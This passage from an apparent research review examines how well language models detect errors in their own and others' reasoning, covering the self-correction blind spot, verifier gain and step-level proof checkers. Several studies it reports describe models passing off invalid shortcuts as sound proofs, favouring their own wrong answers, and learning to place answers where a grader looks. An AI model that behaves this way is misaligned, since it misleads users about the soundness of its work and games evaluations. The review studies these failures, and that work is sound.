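| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 (24.4%) |
| QwQ 32B Preview (thinking) | 115 | 1 (0.9%) |

The paper reports shortcut rates of 8.7% (10/115) for Qwen 72B and 2.4% (1/41) for QwQ, but the researchers seem to have swapped the two denominators. Elsewhere the paper lists 51 right answers for Qwen 72B, which would make its rate 19.6%. Thinking models took fewer shortcuts in all three pairs, though the two DeepSeek models differed by only one case. The researchers treat the rates as lower bounds. When they replaced the judge with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 34.8% of the ordinary Claude model's right answers and 22.8% of the thinking version's, but they do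 not report reviewing those flags by hand.

Some of the shortcuts are crude. One 2015 problem is to find the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all triangles with whole-number sides a, b and c. Claude used a formula that holds only when the terms shrink to add up 2 + 4 + 8 + … and got −2, but still reached the right answer, 17/21.

To test whether the models knew that such steps were illogical, the researchers gave each model its own solutions in a separate chat and had it judge the steps. R1 and both versions of Claude flagged at least one step in every solution with a confirmed shortcut. V3 did so in only one of its three such solutions and Qwen 72B in only three of ten, while QwQ flagged no steps in its only one.

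Flagging at least one step in a solution is weak evidence, because the ordinary Claude model also did so in 40 of its 56 other solutions. The counts for individual steps are better evidence: Claude flagged 17 of its 21 confirmed shortcuts (81%) but only 88 of its 1,240 other steps (7%), and some of those 88 may be real faults that the original judge missed. The thinking version flagged 6 of its 10 shortcuts, even though it was the judge that had picked out those steps in the main search, so its verdict on the same step can change between readings.

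This was much easier than finding a fault in a whole proof. The prompt singled out one step, supplied the reference answer and included a direct question about obviously invalid deductions. One example in the prompt was concluding from a few cases that all cases are covered, which is what Claude had done with the Putnam equation. Breaking up the reasoning may itself help. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that models reliably locate errors when a prompt structures the reasoning as discrete steps.

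Nobody asked the models the same pointed questions in the original chat, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of a new chat. Recognising a fault afterwards, with this much help, also does not establish the paper's suggestion that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors as they make them.

### The same error from two speakers

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested models on errors, such as a statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and changed only who appeared to have made them. In one version of each test, the error appeared in the user's message and the model replied to it. In the other, the identical text appeared as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. If a model corrects the user's error but leaves the same error in its own reply, it must have had the knowledge to correct both.

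The benchmark has three sets of errors: 286 wrong answers to trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems from GSM8K in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder problems in which a language model made genuine mistakes. In one of the harder problems, five Democrats, five Republicans and an independent sit around a table, with each party together. The solution counts 60 orders for each group of five instead of 120, and so gets 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

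Tsui tested 14 open models without special training in long reasoning. The table shows how often they reached the right answer, in per cent.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 − (accuracy on errors in the model's reply)/(accuracy on the same errors in the user's message). It is 0 if the model corrects both equally well and 1 if it corrects only the user's errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Commercial models also had it, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%. Reasoning models showed little or none.

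The effect of "Wait" shows that the models could often correct these errors without being told what was wrong. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test cannot show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The word also implies that something is wrong, much as the request to "find problems" did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

A user's message always calls for a response, but in the published examples the text placed in the model's reply is already a complete answer. The model can therefore stop there, as it does after stating that 1 + 1 is 3. Part of the blind spot may come from this habit of stopping after an answer, rather than from rereading the answer and missing the fault.

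Moving an error into the user's message helped much less when the model had made the error itself. Tsui took mistakes that small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. In the other cases, it is unclear whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it.

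### An error in an unfinished solution

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report robust self-correction, which seems to contradict Tsui. They had seven models each write the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then planted an error in this opening, and the original model continued as if it had written the error itself. In another version, all the models continued from the same openings, written by a different model.

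In one case, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered opening used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued from that opening and calculated an overtime rate of $15. It then identified the correct multiplier in the problem as 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, for five of the seven models.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
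|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The description "robust" fits R1, but the other six models lost an average of 61.6 points when the error was in their own opening. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that models commonly miss simple planted errors. The two studies agree more closely than their summaries suggest. On Tsui's altered GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 27.5% of the errors in its own reply, and Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from 58.0%. Neither design was therefore consistently easier.

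The two studies measure different things. Tsui compares errors in two speakers' turns, which shows how much of a failure comes from the error's position in the conversation. Silver and colleagues always put the error in the model's own turn and compare that solution with one that has no error. The drop in accuracy they report combines errors the model could not recognise with errors it could have recognised but did not look for. Their test also requires the model to continue an unfinished solution, and on the way it may run into a contradiction, such as an overtime rate that conflicts with a number in the problem. An unjustified step in a proof may not produce any contradiction for the model to find.

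The last two columns of the table keep the speaker fixed and change who wrote the opening, which Tsui's test does not do. This changed accuracy by less than five points for six of the seven models, so the error's presence in the model's own turn mattered, regardless of who had written the words around it. The exception was QwQ. Silver and colleagues conclude from the completions that it adopts its self-questioning style only when the opening is written in a similar style.

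### Checking one's own solutions and other models'

Planted errors are convenient, but they may differ from the errors a model makes itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used natural errors instead. They collected solutions from 37 models in seven families to nine kinds of task with checkable answers, such as Sudoku, contest mathematics and science questions. A model acting as checker read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about it, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". It judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

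The study's main measure is verifier gain, which is the share of right answers among the solutions the checker accepts minus the share among all solutions. For the imaginary checker from the first section, 39% of the accepted proofs and 30% of all proofs were valid, so the gain is 9 percentage points. This is the improvement a user can expect from generating solutions until the checker accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this with up to ten attempts per problem and confirmed that the measure predicts the real improvement.

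Models gained the least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking solutions by other models in their family, and the most from checking solutions by models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate checkers overall. But they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

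To test whether resemblance was the cause, the researchers turned each solution into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and content, and compared the lists of different models. The more a solver's solutions resembled the checker's own, the more of the solver's incorrect solutions the checker accepted. This held both within and between model families.

These comparisons do not separate the effect of authorship from how hard the errors are to spot. A strong model's mistakes tend to be on hard questions, while a weak model from another family also makes blatant ones. A strong checker would therefore accept more of its own wrong solutions even if it had no preference for them. A fair comparison has to account for how convincing each model's errors are to every checker.

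*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that allowance outside mathematics, on medical image questions. Across six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had written the answer itself, even when it saw the answer in a fresh context with its authorship hidden.

Training Qwen3 and Qwen 2.5 models to reason reduced how much they gained from checking their own solutions. The trained Qwen3 models solved 35.4% more of the problems than their base versions, and the trained Qwen 2.5 models solved 8.2% more, but both families also accepted their own wrong solutions more often. Training did increase the gain from checking other families' solutions.

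Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek family's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen 2.5's. A keyword count cannot show whether the checks were any good. But an example illustrates how earlier checking could produce the pattern the researchers saw.

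Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 draft answers are wrong, and that the model finds and repairs 24 of them (60%) while it works. The remaining 16 got past its check, so if it checks again in the same way, it will accept nearly all of them. Another checker that also catches 60% of errors, but whose misses are independent of the first model's, would catch about 10 of the 16. The first model then looks like a worse checker because it has already repaired the errors it could find.

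### Few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to how rarely training data includes self-correction. People who write example answers usually submit clean ones, and people who rate answers prefer them. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in eight collections of training examples. In the five collections of ordinary chatbot data, the median example contained none of these words. In two large collections of solutions by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

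Counts alone do not establish a cause, so Tsui also trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, more than 98% of them from outside mathematics. The model's blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average. On the altered school problems, its accuracy on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall also shrinks the blind spot as Tsui defines it, but the rise accounts for most of the change.

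The same model can have the blind spot in one mode and not in another. Across Tsui's three sets, Qwen3-32B had the same knowledge in every condition but recovered from very different shares of the errors in its own reply: 4.5% in non-thinking mode, 79.3% when "Wait" followed the error, and 89.4% in thinking mode.

This is good evidence about why a model does not start to check its work, but it explains much less about why a check fails. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models constantly express doubt about their own work, yet Lu and colleagues found that they gained the least from checking their own solutions. Training on many examples of correction teaches a model to look again, but it may also teach the model to write "Wait" without finding anything.

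### The speaker's trace inside the model

Tsui also looked for the effect of the speaker inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers called activations. For each error, Tsui recorded the activations when the error was in the model's reply and when it was in the user's message, then averaged the difference over many errors. This average is a direction in activation space that represents whose turn it is.

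Tsui then shifted the activations away from "own reply" and towards "user's message" without changing the text. On the altered school problems, Llama's accuracy on errors in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. A stronger shift raised Qwen's accuracy from 19.0% to 60.8%. The position of an error in the conversation therefore affects whether these models correct it, though even with the shift, both models remained less accurate on errors in their own replies than on the user's errors.

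The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly through another mechanism. Tsui suggests that the models learned from ordinary text that such words are often followed by rechecking.

### A proposed mathematical cause

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes instead that an error grows inside the model as it writes. At each step, a matrix describes how a small change in the model's internal state alters the next state. Multiplying these matrices gives a matrix F for the whole text. The spectral radius ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which the most persistent disturbance grows with each repeated application of F.

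The paper states that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. It also states that a marker such as "Wait", with relative strength κ, triggers correction exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The second statement has serious problems. Its proof derives the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), then reverses it without a valid reason. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker would pass it. The paper calls the threshold vacuous in that range, which is the only range where it says the blind spot exists. To explain why "Wait" works, the paper uses ρ = 0.95, but by its own theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

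The theory also does not fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In Tsui's test, the model writes neither version of the error but reads both as pasted text. An error that grows as the model writes therefore cannot explain why the model treats the two versions differently.

The paper's measurements agree with its main claim. Two ordinary models had estimated ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, while two reasoning models had values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But training for reasoning could have changed ρ and the blind spot separately. Because the measurements cover only four text models and the proof is faulty, the theory adds little to the explanation from training data.

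### What a fresh context removes

A fresh context contains the proof but none of the conversation that produced it. This removes the label that marks the text as the model's own, and the plans and earlier claims that might make a bad step look reasonable. A fresh context also includes an explicit request to check, so the model cannot just stop. If the error's position were the main obstacle, a fresh context should help a great deal.

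*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on computer code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, planted five errors in each, and then reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of planted errors it found, the percentage of its reported errors that matched a planted one, and F1, a score that combines the two.

| Review | Errors found | Complaints that matched | F1 |
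|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, piece only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Original session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The fresh session beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single review in that session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, but Song withdrew part of that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. Language is also a confound, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in fresh sessions were in English. Every condition found fewer than 30% of the errors.

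The small difference between reviewing in the original chat and in a new one makes sense if much of the blind spot Tsui describes comes from models not starting to check their work. A user who asks for a review in the original chat already prompts that check, so a new chat has less left to fix. This is only one interpretation of a small study that used planted errors. A new chat might help more with a long proof that follows pages of abandoned attempts than with a short tutorial.

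A fresh context cannot remove a model's own habits. Lu and colleagues presented checking as a separate task, and models were still biased towards solutions similar to their own. Habits can also persist when a model writes solutions. Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which the ordinary Claude model had used a shortcut and had it solve each one twice more from the beginning. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut.

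The paper compares this 65% with the original rate of 18.8%, but the original rate covered only solutions with right answers. Of the 13 new solutions with right answers, five (38%) had a shortcut. This fairer comparison still suggests that the same model repeatedly takes bad steps on certain problems. If the model tends to write the same unjustified step each time it solves a problem, that tendency may also lead it to accept the step when it reads it.

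### What a different model removes

A different model starts with a fresh context and was not trained on exactly the same data or in the same way, so it is less likely to accept the same bad step. This is the best explanation for the larger gains that Lu and colleagues saw from checking across model families, and the own-error effect in the medical tests is consistent with it. Systems such as QED, which works on research problems, also rely on a separate checker.

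A second model is more helpful as a checker when it differs more from the model that wrote the solution. Checkers from other families helped less when the two models' solutions were more alike, and checkers from the same family helped even less. Two companies that train on much the same mathematics, or on each other's outputs, may produce models that miss many of the same errors. Using a checker from a different company is therefore weak evidence of independence, and comparing which errors the two models accept would be a better test.

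The checker also has to understand the mathematics. Lu and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a checker generally rose with its accuracy as a solver, so a weak model from another family may miss faults for lack of knowledge even if it has no bias towards the solution. Few models may be able to check a proof at the limit of what the best models can do, and those few may resemble the model that wrote it more than weaker models would. Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped more in Sudoku, logic puzzles and contest mathematics than in questions that depend on recalled facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

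## Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

People hope that models can check their own work largely because checking a solution seems easier than finding one. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* gives the example of an author planning a book tour by plane on a fixed budget. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of cities, so finding a cheap enough one may take impossibly long. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that it visits every city and adding up the fares. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It is still open, though most experts expect the answer to be no.

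The idea that checking a proof is easier than writing one fits proofs in Lean better than proofs in prose. A program can check a Lean proof quickly by applying fixed rules to each step, while nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

### What the reader has to supply

A written proof is short because its writer leaves out what a reader can fill in. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) compares the written and Lean proofs of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent result in combinatorics. The written proof has 17 labelled statements, such as theorems and lemmas, while the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, their nearest equivalent. Even if the written proof's 67 numbered formulas and 15 to 20 definitions are counted too, the Lean version has about nine times as many items.

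Some of the extra material is bookkeeping that only a computer needs, but some of it is reasoning. In an example from *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025), a human reader sees at once that a + √b = 2 + √22 gives a = 2 and b = 22, but a formal proof needs an argument by contradiction. If a and b are whole numbers and a is not 2, then √b = (2 − a) + √22. Squaring both sides gives b = (2 − a)² + 22 + 2(2 − a)√22, which would make √22 a fraction, but it is irrational. The step is false if a and b can be any real numbers, since a = 0 and b = (2 + √22)² also fit. So before accepting the step, a checker must notice the whole-number condition, which may appear much earlier in the text.

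Whether a step is valid can even depend on what the reader supplies. DeDeo and Duede present a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. It assumes that N is the largest prime and defines M as the product of all the numbers up to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M. The next step is "Therefore M is prime", which contradicts the assumption because M is larger than N.

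DeDeo and Duede call the step to "M is prime" incorrect, because a number with no divisors from 2 to N can still be composite. For N = 5, for instance, M is 121, which is 11 × 11. But the step does follow from the proof's assumption that no prime is larger than N. Under that assumption, a composite M would need a prime factor no larger than N, and it has none. The proof leaves out this reason, so a strict checker could reasonably reject it and a generous one could reasonably accept it.

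*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a checking prompt that sets two conditions for flagging a gap: the rest of the proof must depend on it, and a competent reader must be unable to fill it by standard methods. To apply the second condition, the checker has to try to fill the gap, which is itself a small proof problem.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, builds a method on this idea. A model expands each step into a fuller derivation along the same lines and records which statements come from the proof itself, which come from outside sources and which are elementary. Sun treats a step the model cannot expand as suspect but not as proven flawed, because the model may have failed to find a valid argument that exists.

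A model checking a prose proof therefore has to do some proving itself, but it doesn't have to choose a strategy, which is often the hardest part. However, it has to follow the argument it is given, even if it could have chosen a more familiar approach when writing its own proof.

### Measuring the advantage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement that comes from using a checker's verdicts to select among a model's solutions. Let G be the model that writes the solutions and C the checker. For a given problem, G(y) is the probability that G writes solution y, and w(y) is a weight that depends on C's verdict on y. Selection turns G into a new distribution, G_C, in which

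G_C(y) ∝ G(y) · w(y).

If J is the average true score, such as the share of right answers, then

gap(G, C) = J(G_C) − J(G).

In self-checking, G and C are the same model. The simplest weight is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one, which amounts to picking at random among the accepted solutions.

Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times and gets it right four times. It accepts three of the four right attempts and two of the six wrong ones. A random pick from all ten is right 40% of the time, and a random pick from the five accepted attempts is right 60% of the time, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement. Here the room for improvement is 60 points, from 40% to 100%, so the relative gap is 20/60, or a third.

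If the model had instead accepted two of the right attempts and three of the wrong ones, a pick from the accepted five would be right 40% of the time, and the gap would be zero. With p, v and f as in the first section (the share of valid attempts, the share of those that the checker accepts, and the share of invalid attempts that it accepts), the gap on a single problem is

p(1 − p)(v − f) / (pv + (1 − p)f).

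A model gains nothing from checking its own proofs if it accepts wrong attempts as readily as right ones. The accepted attempts are then no better than a random sample, and generating a thousand more would not help. The gain is also zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, because there is nothing to choose between. Even a model that scores well as a checker may gain nothing. If 90% of its attempts are right and it accepts every attempt, its checking is 90% accurate but removes no wrong proofs.

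Song and colleagues calculate the gap for each problem and then average over problems. A checker that only detects which problems are hard gets no credit, because it gives every attempt at a problem the same verdict. Lu and colleagues' verifier gain compares the same two shares but pools the problems, so such a checker could score well without improving the selection of attempts at any problem.

The gap in quality between the solutions a model accepts and its usual output also limits how much the model can gain from training on the accepted ones. Song and colleagues found two models that improved by more than this gap after such training. They traced the extra improvement to formatting, because the models had learned to put their answers where the grading program checked for them.

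### Easy to check in principle

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models (models not further trained as chatbots) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and checked each one once. The models are old, but the pattern across tasks is still informative.

On school and contest mathematics, the smallest models had no gap with almost every way of asking for a verdict. With some ways of asking, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly.

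A problem can be easy to check in the computer scientist's sense even if a particular model can't check it reliably. Checking a completed sudoku grid, for example, only requires looking for repeated digits, yet on 288 four-by-four puzzles, the Qwen 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained practically nothing from selection. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles in a single attempt and 25.8% with selection.

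The phrase "generation-verification gap" can also mean, more loosely, that models are better at judging answers than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. This is compatible with the trivia result, because recognising the right answer helps with selection only if the model produces it in at least one attempt.

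Selection also has diminishing returns. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen 1.5 models on solutions to school math problems that the models had generated and accepted themselves. The gain from selection fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size they tried. The solutions also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected rare but correct answers.

The relative gap grows with scale, which seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that strong reasoning models gain the least from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the age of the models, since newer ones already check their work as they solve a problem.

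### Right answers that the model does not pick

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) tested newer models on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and then chose one itself.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight solutions on 54.7% of the 86 problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%. The difference is 11 problems where it produced a right answer but picked a wrong one. Majority voting did not fix this.

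Jain's "cliff" measures how far a model falls short of perfect selection, while Song and colleagues' gap measures how much it gains over no selection, so a model can have both. According to Jain, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the available improvement and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If the available improvement is the difference in accuracy between a single attempt and perfect selection, GPT-5.4-mini's single attempts were right about 35% of the time. Its judgement then added about 7 of a possible 20 percentage points, which made it useful but far from reliable.

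Jain also reports that the cliff widens with capability, because the better solver of the two models had the larger shortfall. One comparison between models from different companies isn't enough to establish a trend. The shortfall also depends on how many problems a model solves in only some attempts, not just on how well it chooses.

The results with outside checkers are also tentative because they come from only 86 problems. A stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points (three problems) over the model's own choice, and a weaker one made it 2.3 points (two problems) worse.

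All these figures measure final answers, so a chosen solution counts as right even if its reasoning contains an invalid step. A model choosing among eight solutions to an AIME problem can also infer that some are wrong when their answers differ, but proofs of the same theorem all end with the same statement, so the model has to compare the arguments to find any disagreement.

### Does learning to solve teach checking?

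If solving and checking used the same skill, training a model to solve problems would also make it a better checker. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, and also tested whether training a model to check makes it better at solving. They trained two copies of each model for 1,000 steps on the same mathematics problems, using the same form of reinforcement learning.

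One copy earned a reward for each correct final answer. The other also wrote solutions, but earned a reward only for correctly judging whether those solutions were right. The researchers balanced the solutions it judged so that half were right and half wrong, and left out problems on which every attempt had failed. Without this balance, a model could earn a high reward by always giving the more common verdict.

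They then tested checking on solutions written by another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and tested solving on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model size | Checking, before training | Checking, after learning to solve | Checking, after learning to check | Solving, after learning to solve | Solving, after learning to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
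| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not bring a matching improvement in checking, while learning to check does improve solving. Results from the two smaller models support the first claim. Those from the largest do not, since learning to solve improved its checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as learning to check did (5.0). With only three small models tested, it is unclear whether the largest model's result is due to chance or is the start of a trend with size.

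The second claim is more surprising, because the models that learned to check never earned a reward for solving a problem, yet overall they solved about as many as the models that learned to solve. The 7B model also used fewer tokens per problem, averaging 1,152 after learning to check and 4,458 after learning to solve. But it did worse on some tests, such as the 2025 AIME, where it scored 11.7% after learning to check and 18.1% after learning to solve. Learning to check also required an answer key to determine whether each verdict was right, so these models relied on outside information to improve.

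A test of answer selection gives more direct evidence about the gap. The 1.5B model answered each problem many times, and the researchers compared a plain majority vote with one that also used the model's own verdicts on its answers. Adding the verdicts changed accuracy on four problem sets by between −2.2 and +0.2 points for the version trained to solve problems, and by between 0 and +3.4 points for the version trained to check solutions. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to one more correct answer.

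Alternating between training to solve and training to check gave higher average solving accuracy than training only to solve at every model size (22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%), although the 3B model did just as well when trained only to check. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the two rewards teaching complementary skills. As in Jain's study, a solution counts as "correct" if its final answer is right.

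### The same test on proofs

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on proofs. As a control, they trained Qwen3-4B to solve 19,200 problems with a final-answer reward. Its accuracy on separate problems of the same kind rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. Before and after training, they also had it label every step of 200 unfamiliar proofs, half of them flawed, and gave credit for a proof only if every label was right. Its score went from 48.2% to 48.3%. On four other tests of checking, it scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower after training.

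The same model reached 74.7% on the 200 proofs after as many training updates on checking. It therefore had room to improve as a checker, but getting better at solving did not make it better at checking. This result comes from one small model and a fairly short run, and Chen and colleagues' 7B model is a counterexample on final answers. Lu and colleagues also found that, across many models, better solvers are generally more accurate checkers. Both findings can hold if the differences that make some models stronger, such as size or breadth of training data, improve both skills, while extra practice at getting final answers mainly improves solving.

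### Using Lean to label prose

To train a checker, the researchers needed proofs with each step labeled correct or incorrect. Human labels are expensive, and an answer key doesn't help with proofs, so LeanPRM gets its labels from Lean.

A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps, pairing each sentence of prose with one or more lines of Lean code. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because with feedback it would repair the mistakes the researchers want to collect. Lean checks the code in order. Steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failed step and all later ones are labelled "incorrect". A second model call then judges whether the failure was mathematical or only a matter of Lean's syntax, and can try once to repair the syntax. This process produces 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and 4,264 of the proofs contain an error.

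The checker sees only the prose. For each proof, it labels the steps and gives an overall verdict, and its reward is

0.7 × (step score) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

For a flawed proof, the step score is the share of correct steps that the checker labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the checker flags only step 6. The step score is 1 × ½ = 0.5, and the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Because the two shares are multiplied, a checker that gives every step of this proof the same label gets a step score of zero. For a valid proof, the step score is 1 if the checker accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

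The labels' weak point is that the Lean code may not match the prose. A sound sentence can come with faulty Lean code and be wrongly labeled "incorrect". Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of several error types without seeing the labels. In each of the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 13 of the 30 steps to be sound. The true number may be lower, since another Claude model wrote the steps and models tend to be lenient towards their own family's work. The result still suggests that many of the "incorrect" labels are wrong.

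One of the paper's showcase examples appears to have this fault. The theorem concerns 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, and each can appear an odd or even number of times in a number's factorization, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible types of number. According to step 5, any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs of matching type. The argument is that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a type, so that pair can be set aside and the process repeated.

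The step is a complete argument, but it is labeled an unjustified assumption. Its Lean code, which failed, identifies each pair by the square root of its product, so it would count {1, 16} and {2, 8} as the same pair. The written proof makes that mistake only in step 6, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected. The benchmark marked both models wrong.

Despite the noisy labels, the trained checker helped somewhat in selecting proofs. The researchers took 30 Olympiad-level problems, each with about 33 proofs that humans had graded. For each problem, they drew 16 proofs and picked one at random from those the checker accepted. The pick was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice from all 16. A checker trained in the same way on PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solutions to problems with short answers, reached 33.2%. It accepted about 79% of all the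 proofs, although only 30% were correct, so it ruled out few of the incorrect ones.

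## How well do models find faults in proofs, and which methods find more?

A model that misses a certain kind of fault in other authors' proofs will probably miss it in its own. It may do even worse on its own proofs because models favour their own solutions, although its working notes may show which steps were difficult. A model's skill at checking proofs in general is therefore a rough upper limit on its skill at checking its own, and researchers have measured the general skill far more often.

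Many of these studies report balanced F1. If v is the share of valid proofs that a checker accepts and r the share of invalid proofs that it rejects, then

balanced F1 = 2vr / (v + r).

The imaginary checker from the first section accepts 90% of valid proofs (v) and rejects 40% of invalid ones (r), so it scores 55.4 out of 100. Tossing a coin scores 50, and accepting every proof scores 0. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of v and r, which is 65% for the same checker. Neither measure depends on what share of the proofs are valid.

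### Contest proofs, step by step

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as incorrect. The table shows balanced F1 for judging each step, judging the whole solution, and naming the first incorrect step.

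| Checker | Each step | Whole solution | First incorrect step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weak checkers failed because they marked nearly every step correct. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then stated it in general, much like Claude's step in the Putnam run. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the claim without mentioning the generalisation.

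Locating a mistake was harder than noticing one. Gemini's score for naming the first incorrect step rose from 52.5 to 62.8 when it was prompted to judge every step instead of giving only the number of the first bad one. GPT-5 also improved with this prompt, but several weaker models did worse. gpt-oss-120B's score on individual steps rose with more reasoning, from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks hardly changed the score of the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

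The three models that wrote the solutions also checked their own. On most problems, each labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A checker that called every step correct would match the writer's share exactly, so a larger share means only that the model flagged more bad steps than good ones. Pandit and colleagues go further and take the result as a sign that checking is easier than solving.

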